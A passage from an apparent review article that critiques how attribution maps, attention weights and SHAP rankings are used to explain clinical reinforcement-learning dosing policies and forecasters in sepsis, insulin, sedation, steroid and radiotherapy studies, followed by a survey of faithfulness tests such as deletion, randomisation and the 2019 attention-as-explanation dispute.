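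Khokhar and colleagues also changed the inputs directly. Lowering recent glucose changed the predicted probability of a low by 0.40 to 0.82 on average, depending on the network and horizon, while changing laboratory or monitoring data generally changed it by less than 0.012. These results support the ranking, but the inputs did not include insulin doses or meals. The researchers describe the changes in probability as measures of sensitivity, not causal effects, and state that the system is not for insulin dosing.

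### Blood pressure under four treatments

The same confusion between treatment and illness can arise in forecasters for intensive care. Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is low, so a network could learn to associate the drug with low pressure even though the drug raises it. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce this bias during training. The method repeatedly drew small random samples from each treatment group and trained the network to represent the groups similarly while also learning to predict outcomes.

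They then examined one patient with septic shock, a form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. The network forecast the patient's blood pressure over 12 hours with no treatment, a vasopressor, mechanical ventilation, or both. The forecast pressure recovered gradually without treatment. It rose faster with the vasopressor, as it should, but eventually went above the normal range. It rose highest with both treatments.

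Integrated gradients ranked respiratory rate first, with a contribution of 0.25, followed by heart rate (0.22), tidal volume, which is the amount of air in each breath (0.20), blood vessel resistance (0.18) and oxygen saturation (0.15). These numbers are magnitudes, so they don't show which measurements raised the forecast. The study also reports four forecasts for the patient but only one ranking, so the ranking can't explain why the vasopressor forecast is higher than the one without treatment.

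A language model turned the forecasts and contributions into a written rationale with preference scores of 40% for the vasopressor, 30% for no treatment, 20% for ventilation and 10% for both. The patient's doctors decided not to increase the vasopressor, and the blood pressure returned to stable levels. That outcome fits the forecast of a gradual recovery without treatment, but it can't show whether the vasopressor would have been better or worse for this patient.

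## Which inputs do the maps show as driving doses in reinforcement learning policies?

Published explanations of reinforcement learning policies for intensive care most often rank heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen measurements and scores of overall illness near the top. Doctors watch the same measurements, so the rankings look sensible. They are harder to check than the insulin plots in the previous section, where the reader knew that insulin should lower glucose. There is no such simple physiological rule for whether a higher heart rate should raise or lower a steroid dose. Many of the rankings also describe something other than the system's recommended dose.

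### Attention maps of three sepsis policies

In *Deep Attention Q-Network for Personalized Treatment Recommendation*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for dosing fluids and vasopressors on the records of 6,164 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The policy chooses from 25 dose combinations, like Raghu and colleagues' policy, but it receives the patient's history in four-hour steps as well as the latest measurements. Four attention layers weight the past steps, and a final layer converts the result into 25 Q-values.

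The attention weights apply to time steps rather than variables, so Ma and colleagues looked for what the highly weighted steps had in common. They correlated each layer's weights with the SOFA organ-failure score, the change in SOFA and lactate. All twelve correlations were positive. The strongest were 0.72 between the second layer and the change in SOFA, 0.63 between the first layer and SOFA, and 0.58 between the third layer and lactate. They concluded that the policy gives more weight to past moments when the patient was sicker, much as a clinician would.

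But high SOFA, rising SOFA and high lactate are exactly what the reward penalises. The network needs them to predict future reward, whether or not they help it choose between doses. The researchers also note this link to the reward, and present it as a sign that the attention works as intended. They trained a second policy, for patients with acute low blood pressure, with a reward based on blood pressure and urine output. If its attention weights were concentrated on those two measurements instead, that would suggest that the maps mainly reflect what the designers chose to reward.

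The map also doesn't show why the policy chose one dose over the others, because the same weights are used to compute all 25 Q-values. For the example patients, the researchers plotted each layer against whichever measure correlated best with it, which makes the match look closer than it would if they had chosen the measures in advance.

Abdul Rahman and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by using relevance propagation, which starts from one chosen output. They trained their policy on 19,633 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and published a map for one patient's fifth dosing decision, in which steps 2 and 3 received the most relevance. In a second map, which covered seven severity scores, the liver score received the most relevance.

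The scores in the map are goals, so the map does not show that the patient's liver function influenced the dose. Besides asking for survival, the user of this policy specifies how ill the patient should be at the next step, with separate scores for the circulation, lungs, nervous system, kidneys, liver, blood and other systems. The patient's measurements enter separately, as part of the state. During training, the researchers set each goal to the score the patient reached four hours later. The network therefore learned which doses tended to come before a given liver score, and the map shows that the liver goal mattered more to this prediction than the other six goals.

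The user could test this by requesting a different liver score and checking whether the dose changes. The discussion of the map doesn't describe what happened to the patient at steps 2 and 3, so readers can't judge whether the emphasis on those steps makes medical sense. A single patient also can't show what usually drives the policy's doses.

### A policy that two other models can overrule

The third attention study, *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026), used records from MIMIC-III and eICU. Its system chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both, but doesn't set the amount. The system's reinforcement learning policy has an attention module that weights 30 inputs. The published plot, which covers only part of the system, shows one patient's inputs as lines over time, with thicker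 lines for higher weights. Mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, has the thickest line.

Here too, the leading input is part of the reward. At each step, the policy receives 0.3 if mean arterial pressure is above 65 mmHg, 0.3 if oxygen saturation is above 94% and 0.2 if lactate is below 2. It loses 1 if the patient dies within 48 hours.

The policy doesn't always have the last word. Two other models estimate how likely fluids and vasopressors are to be the right choice: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. For each treatment, the system takes the higher of the two estimates and applies this rule:

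$$a^* = \begin{cases} \text{fluids} & \text{if } p_{fluid} > \omega \text{ and } p_{fluid} > p_{vaso} \\ \text{vasopressor} & \text{if } p_{vaso} > \omega \text{ and } p_{vaso} > p_{fluid} \\ a_{RL} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\omega$ is a threshold and $a_{RL}$ is the reinforcement learning policy's choice. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, XGBoost gives fluids a probability of 0.7, and TabNet gives them 0.3. Suppose also that neither model favours vasopressors, but the policy chooses one. The system then recommends fluids, but the attention plot describes the network that chose the vasopressor.

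The study's results suggest that this matters a great deal for fluids. Kumar and colleagues found that when doctors gave fluids alone, the reinforcement learning policy matched their choice 15% of the time and the full system matched it 60% of the time. At least three quarters of the system's matching fluid recommendations must therefore have come from the other two models, and the attention plot does not show how those models reached them.

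An XGBoost model trained to predict the doctors' choices also ranked the inputs quite differently. The ranking uses *gain*, the average improvement in the trees' fit when they split on an input:

| Input | Gain |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 911 |
| Platelets | 732 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 240 |
| Hours since admission to intensive care | 180 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale (level of consciousness) | 138 |
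| Ethnicity | 117 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 |
| Random noise, added as a check | 0.9 |

Mean arterial pressure ranks first in the attention plot but a distant third here. This may be partly because systolic pressure carries much of the same information, so the trees can split on either. Even together, though, the two pressures have less than half the gain of oxygen saturation.

Ethnicity ranks above systolic blood pressure, and Kumar and colleagues do not discuss why. The model predicts what doctors did, so the ranking could reflect differences between groups in illness, treatment or the hospitals they attended. The attention plot does not reveal this issue. A hospital would want to know which of these differences explains the ranking before letting such a model overrule any decision.

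The system also uses a separate language model to write a rationale. The prompt combines the patient's condition, the selected treatment and passages from a sepsis knowledge base. As the paper describes it, the prompt includes neither the attention weights nor any record of which model made the decision. One sample output attributes vasopressor treatment to persistent low blood pressure and high lactate. These findings are a good medical reason to give a vasopressor, but the language model had no information about whether they drove the system's choice.

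The reported sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, is 4.7, while common settings are between 0 and 1. Unless that number is a misprint, the model could generate quite different rationales for the same patient and treatment on different runs.

### Rankings from models that imitate the policy

Some studies explain a surrogate instead of the policy itself. In an early and influential example from 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into clusters and worked out the best fluid and vasopressor doses for each. They then ranked the inputs using random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, as surrogates for the policy.

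A surrogate is a natural choice for this kind of policy, which works like a lookup table and has no attention weights or useful gradients. Every patient in a cluster gets the same recommendation, so a fall in blood pressure changes the dose only if it moves the patient into another cluster, and then the dose may jump. But a single importance score for blood pressure cannot show where those jumps occur.

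Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a policy to dose the sedative dexmedetomidine to prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care. They used data from 2,531 intensive care admissions at Seoul National University Hospital. Every six hours, the policy uses 35 inputs to choose a dose between 0 and 1.5 micrograms per kilogram per hour. The reward is 1 if the patient gets through the stay without delirium and −1 if delirium occurs.

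To explain the learned policy, they used LightGBM to train two tree-based surrogates, one to predict the policy's doses and the other to predict the doctors' doses. SHAP ranked the same four inputs highest for both: the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, heart rate, body temperature and platelet count. The next most important input for the doctors' doses was propofol, another sedative, followed by the Glasgow Coma Scale. For the learned policy, it was bilirubin, a marker of liver function.

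Despite the similar rankings, the learned policy recommended much lower doses than the doctors gave. Among patients who developed delirium, the doctors' average dose was 0.236 and the policy's was 0.117. Among the others, the averages were 0.153 and 0.090. A ranking by absolute SHAP values doesn't show this difference, because it includes neither the average dose nor the direction of each effect. Suppose one rule starts at 0.24 and adds 0.05 for each standard deviation of heart rate above average, while another starts at 0.12 and subtracts 0.05 for each. Heart rate gets the same importance in both, although a faster heart rate raises the sedative dose under the first rule and lowers it under the second.

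Lee and colleagues also divided the admissions into four groups, by whether the doctors' doses were close to the policy's and whether delirium occurred, and trained new surrogates for each group. Among admissions where the doses differed, blood acidity and a marker of inflammation were prominent in the group with delirium, while oxygen, systolic blood pressure and carbon dioxide were more prominent in the group without it. The researchers interpreted this as the model giving more weight to other inputs and missing signs of inflammation in the latter group.

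The policy applies the same rule to both groups because it has no information at the time of dosing about who will later develop delirium, so it can't have shifted its focus in this way. The rankings may differ because the groups contain different kinds of patients, or because the researchers trained a separate surrogate for each.

In a further analysis, the researchers combined the inputs into principal components, which are weighted mixtures of inputs that tend to vary together, and then ran SHAP on the components. For the learned policy, the top component mainly reflected norepinephrine and dopamine, two drugs that support the circulation. For the doctors' doses, it mainly reflected midazolam and morphine, which sedate patients and relieve pain. None of these drugs ranked near the top when each input was scored separately. Both rankings come from the same doses, so the top inputs depend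 partly on how the analyst groups the inputs.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogates are indirect and may not capture what influences the original policies. It is also unclear whether the policy performs well. One evaluation method gave it a value of 0.39, against −0.05 for the doctors. Another gave it −0.48, against 0.28 for the doctors, but that estimate effectively rested on about three of the 2,531 admissions.

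### Rankings computed on the network itself

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, ranked inputs without a surrogate. Their sepsis policy chooses one of nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors every hour. Some of its 41 inputs, such as the volume of blood pumped per heartbeat and the resistance of the blood vessels, were not measured directly. A separate network infers them from the patient's history using a simple mathematical model of the circulation.

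The researchers shuffled one input at a time and measured the average change in the Q-values across all states and all nine treatments. For scale, the final reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death.

| Rank | Input | Average change in Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nervous-system score | 0.66 |
| 2 | Blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function) | 0.46 |
| 3 | SOFA | 0.42 |
| 4 | Heart rate | 0.36 |
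| 5 | Haemoglobin | 0.26 |
| 9 | Mean blood pressure | 0.22 |

Mean blood pressure ranks only ninth, even though the same policy recommended vasopressors much more often as blood pressure fell. The two results are compatible because the shuffling test measures how much an input changes the predicted outlook (the Q-values), averaged over all nine treatments. If a worse nervous-system score lowers all nine Q-values by 2, its importance is 2, but the recommended treatment stays the same. A fall in blood pressure that raises the Q-value of one vasopressor treatment by 0.3 and leaves the other eight unchanged may change the recommendation, although its average effect is only about 0.03.

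Permutation also underrates overlapping inputs, and this network receives systolic, diastolic and mean pressure, along with the inferred resistance and blood volume per beat.

The Q-values are also only one part of the final recommendation. Nanayakkara and colleagues proposed ranking the treatments by a preference score:

$$P(s,a) = \beta\,\text{softmax}\left(Q(s,a)\right) + (1-\beta)\,G(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

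$G$ is the estimated probability that a clinician would choose the treatment, $u$ measures the network's uncertainty, and the user sets $\beta$ and $\lambda$. In an invented example with two treatments, the Q-values give shares of 0.55 to a vasopressor and 0.45 to no treatment, while clinicians would choose them with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If uncertainty plays no role, a $\beta$ of 0.9 gives scores of 0.515 and 0.485, so the system recommends the vasopressor. A $\beta$ of 0.5 gives 0.375 and 0.625, so the system recommends no treatment, although the permutation ranking is the same in both cases.

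Zhang and colleagues applied SHAP to the doses recommended by their steroid policy, which was trained on data from 3,070 sepsis patients. Once a day, the policy chooses a dose level between no steroid and more than 400 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. The most influential inputs were sex, heart rate, systolic blood pressure and respiratory rate, and the ranking for the doctors' doses was very similar. The researchers present the ranking as a description of the learned policy, not as evidence of what steroids do.

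It is odd that sex ranks first, because standard steroid doses for sepsis are the same for men and women. The result may come partly from how SHAP treats inputs with only two values. In a linear model, an input's average absolute SHAP value is its coefficient (ignoring the sign) multiplied by its average distance from the mean. With 48% women and values of 0 and 1, the average distance for sex is 2 × 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.5. If heart rate is also scaled from 0 to 1, most patients are near the middle, and the average distance might be 0.1. Sex would then rank above heart rate even if its coefficient were only a quarter as large. Plotting the difference in dose between otherwise identical men and women would show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

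The choice of inputs also limits what this ranking can contain. The researchers kept the 17 of 29 candidate inputs that best predicted death in hospital. This would have removed, before training, any input that is important for choosing a steroid dose but adds little to a prediction of death. Doctors often give steroids in sepsis when blood pressure stays low despite vasopressors, but the vasopressor dose is not among the 17, so it can influence the policy only indirectly, for example through the SOFA score.

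Previous steroid treatment is not on the list of inputs either, but the article says that prior steroid exposure reflected treatment history in the SHAP analysis. SHAP cannot assign a contribution to an input the network doesn't have, so either the list or the interpretation must be wrong. If the list is right, the policy cannot directly distinguish a patient on the third day of a steroid course from one who has never had steroids.

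### Attributions at six stages of training

*New Insights into Automatic Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy* (Abrar, Jia and Chi, 2025) compares several versions of the same policy. In radiotherapy for prostate cancer, a planner sets the priorities and dose limits for the tumour region, the bladder and the rectum, and software then calculates the beam intensities. The policy takes the planner's place. At each step it influences the radiation dose indirectly by raising or lowering one of nine settings, so it has 18 possible actions.

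The network's main input is the dose–volume histogram, a set of curves showing how much of each organ receives at least a given dose. The network also carries a memory of 64 numbers from one step to the next. The researchers applied integrated gradients to the probability of each action, so the attributions concern the policy's actual choices. They did this for six versions of the network, saved between 100,000 and 200,000 steps of a single training run, and tested each on 39 patients.

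For the action that lowers the rectum's priority, the positive contributions in early versions came mainly from the curve for the tumour region, parts of which received too much radiation. In later versions, they came from both the tumour region and the bladder. This makes sense because lowering that priority gives the software more freedom to improve the dose to the other two.

The researchers then measured whether the policy's attributions pointed to the organs that its actions helped. For each action, they added up the contributions by organ and compared them with how much the action reduced each organ's excess dose. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if the tumour region, bladder and rectum contribute 0.1, 0 and 0.3, and the action reduces the excess dose only in the rectum, the similarity is 0.95.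 The averages ranged from about 0.25 in the early versions of the policy to 0.5 in the last three. When the researchers used the improvement in the overall plan score instead of the excess dose, the similarity was below 0.1 in the earliest versions and reached only about 0.2 in the last two. They preferred the first measure partly because its values were higher and separated the versions better, but higher values are not independent evidence that a measure is better.

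Versions with higher similarity also worked faster. The first needed about 22 steps to reach a perfect plan, while the last three needed 12 to 14. The link with plan quality is weaker. The third version had lower similarity than the last three but produced 190 perfect plans out of 195, while they produced 191, 177 and 185. All six versions came from one training run, so similarity and speed may have improved together simply because training continued.

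Abrar and colleagues report that the policy's response to their reference input, which sets the histogram and the memory to zero, changed during training. Early on, the policy gave each action a probability of about 1/18, or 0.06, for this blank input. Later versions gave some actions higher probabilities than others. Suppose an early and a late version both give an action a probability of 0.50 for a real plan, but the late version gives it 0.30 for the blank input. The contributions then add up to 0.44 for the early version and 0.20 for the late one, although both are equally likely to take the action. The researchers expect this problem to affect the exact numbers but not the general trends. Part of each total also goes to the 64 memory values, whose physical meaning they could not determine.

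### An insulin study that explains glucose instead

Taku and colleagues aimed to explain individual insulin recommendations. Their policy chooses among fixed doses such as 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units. As an earlier section noted, their SHAP and LIME plots explain predicted glucose instead. The plots also raise doubts about the glucose predictions themselves:

| Input | SHAP values across many cases | LIME contribution in one case |
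|---|---|---|
| Meal carbohydrate | −25 to +10 | +8.27 |
| Bolus dose | −10 to +5, mostly negative | +2.90 |
| Exercise intensity | Mostly −7 to 0 | +2.27 |
| Exercise duration | −10 to +10 | −0.77 |

The bolus in the single case appears to raise predicted glucose by 2.90 mg/dL. Taku and colleagues suggest that this is because injected insulin takes time to work. But a delay would only explain a contribution close to zero, since insulin that has not started to act doesn't raise glucose.

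A more likely explanation is the error from the previous section, in which a network treats a bolus as a sign of a meal. The researchers could test the two explanations by changing the bolus and forecasting glucose over several horizons. A larger bolus would lower the longer forecasts if the network had learned a delayed but correct effect, but could raise all the forecasts if it had learned the wrong association.

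Timing also doesn't explain why exercise intensity raises the forecast in the LIME plot but mostly lowers it in the SHAP plot. LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because they compare the patient with different alternatives. But a clinician who saw only the LIME plot would misjudge how insulin and exercise usually affect the forecast.

Stranger still, the SHAP plot shows carbohydrates lowering the glucose forecast by about 25 mg/dL for some of the biggest meals. This is the largest value in the plot, more than twice as much as carbohydrates ever raise the forecast. The researchers conclude that carbohydrates raise glucose and don't explain the negative values. Large meals usually come with large boluses, so the network may have attributed the insulin's effect to the meal. The training data may also have included too few large meals.

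In the LIME plot, predicted glucose ranges from 83 to 160 mg/dL. If this range is typical, the forecaster never predicts values below 70 or above 180, where the choice of insulin dose matters most.

The other results are weak evidence of how well the policy controls glucose. The researchers report that glucose was in the target range 64.1% of the time for the policy and 62.1% for a comparison network that only forecasts glucose. That network gives no insulin, so these percentages probably count predicted values rather than treatment results. The data came from 12 people, and training lasted only ten episodes, or passes through the simulated environment. The researchers say this was too few episodes for full convergence and plan to run at least 300.

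They also derive treatment advice from the plots, such as injecting insulin 15 to 20 minutes before a meal if carbohydrates are consistently the main contributor. The policy cannot recommend this because it chooses only the dose size.

### What recurs and what differs

The table compares the eight studies published after the AI Clinician, from the earliest to the most recent.

| Study | Treatment and data | Method | What the method explains | Leading inputs |
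|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | Fluids and vasopressors; MIMIC-III | Permutation | Q-values, averaged over nine treatments | Nervous-system score, blood urea nitrogen, SOFA, heart rate |
| Ma and colleagues | Fluids and vasopressors; 6,164 MIMIC-III patients | Attention weights | Weights shared by all 25 Q-values | Past steps with high or rising SOFA or high lactate |
| Abdul Rahman and colleagues | Fluids and vasopressors; 19,633 MIMIC-III patients | Relevance propagation, one patient | The predicted dose | Steps 2 and 3; requested liver score |
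| Lee and colleagues | Dexmedetomidine; 2,416 patients in Seoul | SHAP | Doses predicted by a surrogate | Inspired oxygen, heart rate, temperature, platelets |
| Abrar and colleagues | Radiotherapy settings; 39 patients | Integrated gradients | Probability of each adjustment | Dose curves of the tumour region and bladder (for one adjustment) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Fluids or vasopressors; MIMIC-III and eICU | Attention weights, one patient | One of three models | Mean arterial pressure |
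| Taku and colleagues | Insulin; 12 people in OhioT1DM | SHAP and LIME | Predicted glucose | Meal carbohydrate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steroids in sepsis; 3,070 MIMIC-IV patients | SHAP | The recommended dose | Sex, heart rate, systolic blood pressure, respiratory rate |

Heart rate is the most consistent result, ranking among the top four inputs in all three intensive care studies that used SHAP or permutation, although the studies concern different drugs. It is specifically relevant to dexmedetomidine, which can slow the heart. But an input that ranks highly for sedatives, steroids and fluids alike may mainly show how ill the patient is. Several other high-ranking inputs, such as SOFA and inspired oxygen, are also general signs of severe illness.

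In both studies that compared the learned policy with the doctors' decisions, the leading inputs for the policy were nearly the same as those for the doctors. Both studies used conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar doses, so some resemblance to the doctors is built in. The similarity therefore may not mean that the policies rediscovered sound medical reasoning.

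The four studies of fluids and vasopressors disagree more. One highlights the nervous-system score, another moments of rising SOFA, the third a requested liver score and the fourth mean arterial pressure. These studies differ in their inputs, rewards, explanation methods and explained outputs, so nobody can tell which difference causes the disagreement. A fairer comparison would change only one of these at a time. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024) took a step toward this by comparing a sepsis policy trained on heart, circulation and breathing measurements alone with policies trained on other sets of inputs. Retraining shows which inputs a policy can do without, whereas a map concerns the inputs one particular policy uses.

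Only three of the eight studies explain the output that determines the final recommendation: the steroid study, the radiotherapy study, and Abdul Rahman and colleagues' map, which covers a single decision for one patient. The weights in Ma and colleagues' study come from the network that recommends the dose, but they are the same for every dose. The other four studies explain a surrogate, one model out of three, Q-values before the system adjusts them, or a glucose forecast. None of the eight reports an attribution for the gap between the recommended dose and the next-best one, which a doctor choosing between two doses would need.

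## Do the maps report what the network computes?

Anyone with a trained network can test a map of it by changing the inputs or the weights, running the network again, and checking whether the output changes as the map implies. These tests don't depend on whether a clinician finds the map convincing. Researchers developed most of them on text and images. The best-known dispute, over attention weights, began in 2019.

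### The 2019 dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks with one attention layer on various text tasks. Two of the tasks used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, one to recognise diabetes and the other to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia.

They ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with how strongly the output responded to each word, measured by gradients. For the diabetes network, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged about 0.4, which means the two rankings agree on which of two words matters more in about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to 0.75, or agreement in about 88% of pairs.

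Next, they kept the trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They often found some. This can be easy, as an invented example shows. If three time steps hold the values 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a sum of 2.00, and the weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 1.93. The two maps highlight opposite ends of the record, but the result is nearly the same. A recurrent network can produce such similar values because its memory carries the same information from step to step. The diabetes network was a partial exception, because changing the weights did change the output when it predicted diabetes. This is probably because a few telltale words in the summary determine the prediction.

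Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from attention by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest. In networks that attend to whole sentences, they removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a random one. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the network's decision. They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, removing items in order of their gradients changed the decision after fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of attention did. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better.

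Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes all its weights with one trained component. They argued that a fair alternative would be a whole network that makes the same predictions with different attention, and they trained such networks. For diabetes, one matched the original's F1 score (a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.775, while its attention differed by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Alternatives therefore exist, but their attention differs less from the original's than the hand-adjusted weights did.

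Wiegreffe and Pinter also passed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.75 with the original network's attention weights and 0.50 with those of a more extreme rival. The original weights therefore carried much more information about which words point to diabetes than the rival's did. On the anaemia task, however, the rival's weights worked just as well.

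Their simplest test fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the network. The diabetes score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but one news task barely changed (0.964 to 0.960). If a network does as well with equal weights, its attention map explains very little. Xue and colleagues' hospital glucose forecaster is close to this case because it was almost as accurate without its attention component.

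Both sides were partly right. The displayed weights are the ones the network applied, even though other weights would have given the same answer. But a clinician who sees a bright cell at 14:00 wants to know whether the dose depended on the data from 14:00, and a high weight alone doesn't show whether it did.

### Deletion tests on clinical records

More recent work measures how much a prediction changes without the highlighted inputs. Suppose a network predicts a 70% risk of death for a patient. Replacing the most highlighted tenth of the inputs with neutral values lowers the prediction to 55%, so the map's *comprehensiveness* is 0.15. Keeping only that tenth and replacing the rest gives 66%, so its *sufficiency* score is 0.04. A good map has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. Random highlighting is the baseline, because removing any tenth of a record may change the output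 somewhat.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three kinds of network and three prediction tasks from MIMIC-IV: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis. Six of the nine combinations had attention layers. Gradient-weighted attention, the family of methods that Abdul Rahman and colleagues used for their sepsis policy, beat random highlighting in all six and beat integrated gradients in four. Integrated gradients and SHAP beat random highlighting in all nine combinations. LIME and DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients, each did worse than random highlighting in three.

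LIME used only 200 variations per explanation, and more might have helped. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 64 hours with LIME, even at that setting, and 300 hours with SHAP. Gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

Fan and colleagues did not score plain attention weights. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) did, for a network that predicts death from MIMIC-III records:

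| Method | Comprehensiveness, top 10% removed | Comprehensiveness, top 30% removed | Sufficiency score, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.045 | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.057 | 0.101 | 0.164 |
| GradSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.168 |
| The paper's own method | 0.082 | 0.200 | 0.004 in size |

Attention did better than integrated gradients on most of these measures, which was unexpected given the 2019 results on text. Integrated gradients did better only when the test removed the top 10%, a result that matters for a doctor who glances at the few brightest cells. Results for one network evidently don't transfer to another, so a developer has to test the map of each dosing network separately. The networks in these two studies all predict outcomes or diagnoses rather than choose doses.

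Some developers design their models to avoid the mixing problem. The forecaster in *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) applies attention only to each variable's latest value, its recent slope and the age of the reading, so a weight on lactate refers to lactate. The researchers report that erasing attention weights confirmed that the maps are faithful. But their formula computes the weights from each variable's identity and the age of its last reading, without using the measured value. A lactate of 1 and a lactate of 8 taken at the same time get the same weight, so the map can't show that the high value mattered.

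The result of a deletion test also depends on the controls and the outcome measured. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026) describes a useful design for an influenza forecaster, which masks the three most-attended of 36 weeks, then three random weeks, then the three least-attended, and compares the changes in forecast error. For a dosing network, it would be better to measure the change in the dose itself, because a faithful map should highlight a misleading input that the network relies on heavily, even though removing that input would reduce forecast error.

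### Random weights

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed an even more basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. A network with random weights no longer recognises anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the upper layers. Its maps mostly traced edges in the picture and would have looked just as convincing for an untrained network.

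Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The maps still showed the outline of the object after randomisation because the method multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the reference. The same can happen with patient data. Suppose a random network has a slope of 0.3 for glucose and 0.5 for insulin on board, and a patient's values are 3 and 0.2 standard deviations above the reference. The contributions are then 0.9 and 0.1, so glucose ranks far ahead, as a diabetes specialist would expect, even though the network has learned nothing.

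Passing this check is a low bar. A map can respond to the weights and still assign the wrong contributions.

### Important times and important variables

Clinical records are harder to explain than single images because importance can belong to a moment, a variable or both. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built artificial data in which they knew which variables carried the signal and when. They trained several kinds of network on it and applied a range of attribution methods. The maps often highlighted the right moments but didn't separate the informative variables from the noise at those moments.

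In an insulin network, this error would make every input recorded around a bolus look important. The researchers proposed a correction called temporal saliency rescaling, which first scores each time step as a whole and then scores the variables within the important steps. The correction doesn't always help much; in the MIMIC-III mortality test above, its overall comprehensiveness was 0.088, compared with 0.086 for integrated gradients.

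### Editing the game

A further problem in reinforcement learning is that researchers often use maps to support claims about an agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested such claims in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Maps of a trained agent highlight the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims for tunnels.

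The researchers edited the game's internal state to move the tunnel. If the agent had a general strategy for tunnels, the highlight should have moved with it. The highlight did not reliably do so, so the agent may have learned something about particular brick layouts instead.

The claim that "the policy raises the vasopressor dose because it has noticed that the patient is deteriorating" likewise goes beyond what the map shows. To test it, a developer would have to simulate the same deterioration in other patients' records, at other times in their stay, and see whether the policy and the map respond.

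### When two methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same network's inputs differently. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026), SHAP gave more weight to laboratory and metabolic values, whereas attention sometimes gave more weight to frequently recorded vital signs. The paper describes this difference as natural because the two methods measure different things. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that neither method can confirm the other.

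Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because two methods that use the same unrealistic replacement values can make the same mistake. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (2026), which studies explanations for the risks of breast cancer radiotherapy, therefore follows its comparison of rankings with a separate test that changes the inputs. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the correlations in their study have the same limit. Gradients are not the ground truth, so a low correlation with them doesn't prove that attention is wrong.

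### What a correct attribution can't settle

Even an attribution computed without any error may not answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in 2024. A one-input example shows the idea. Two invented insulin rules both give 0.8 units at the reference glucose of 160 mg/dL and 2.0 units at the patient's glucose of 220. The first rises steadily. The second climbs quickly, peaks at 200 and then comes down:

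| Glucose (mg/dL) | First rule (units) | Second rule (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 220 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 230 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Contributions must add up to the difference from the reference, and glucose is the only input, so it gets +1.2 under both rules. But a slightly higher glucose would raise the dose under the first rule and lower it under the second, so a reader can't tell from the +1.2 which way the dose would change.

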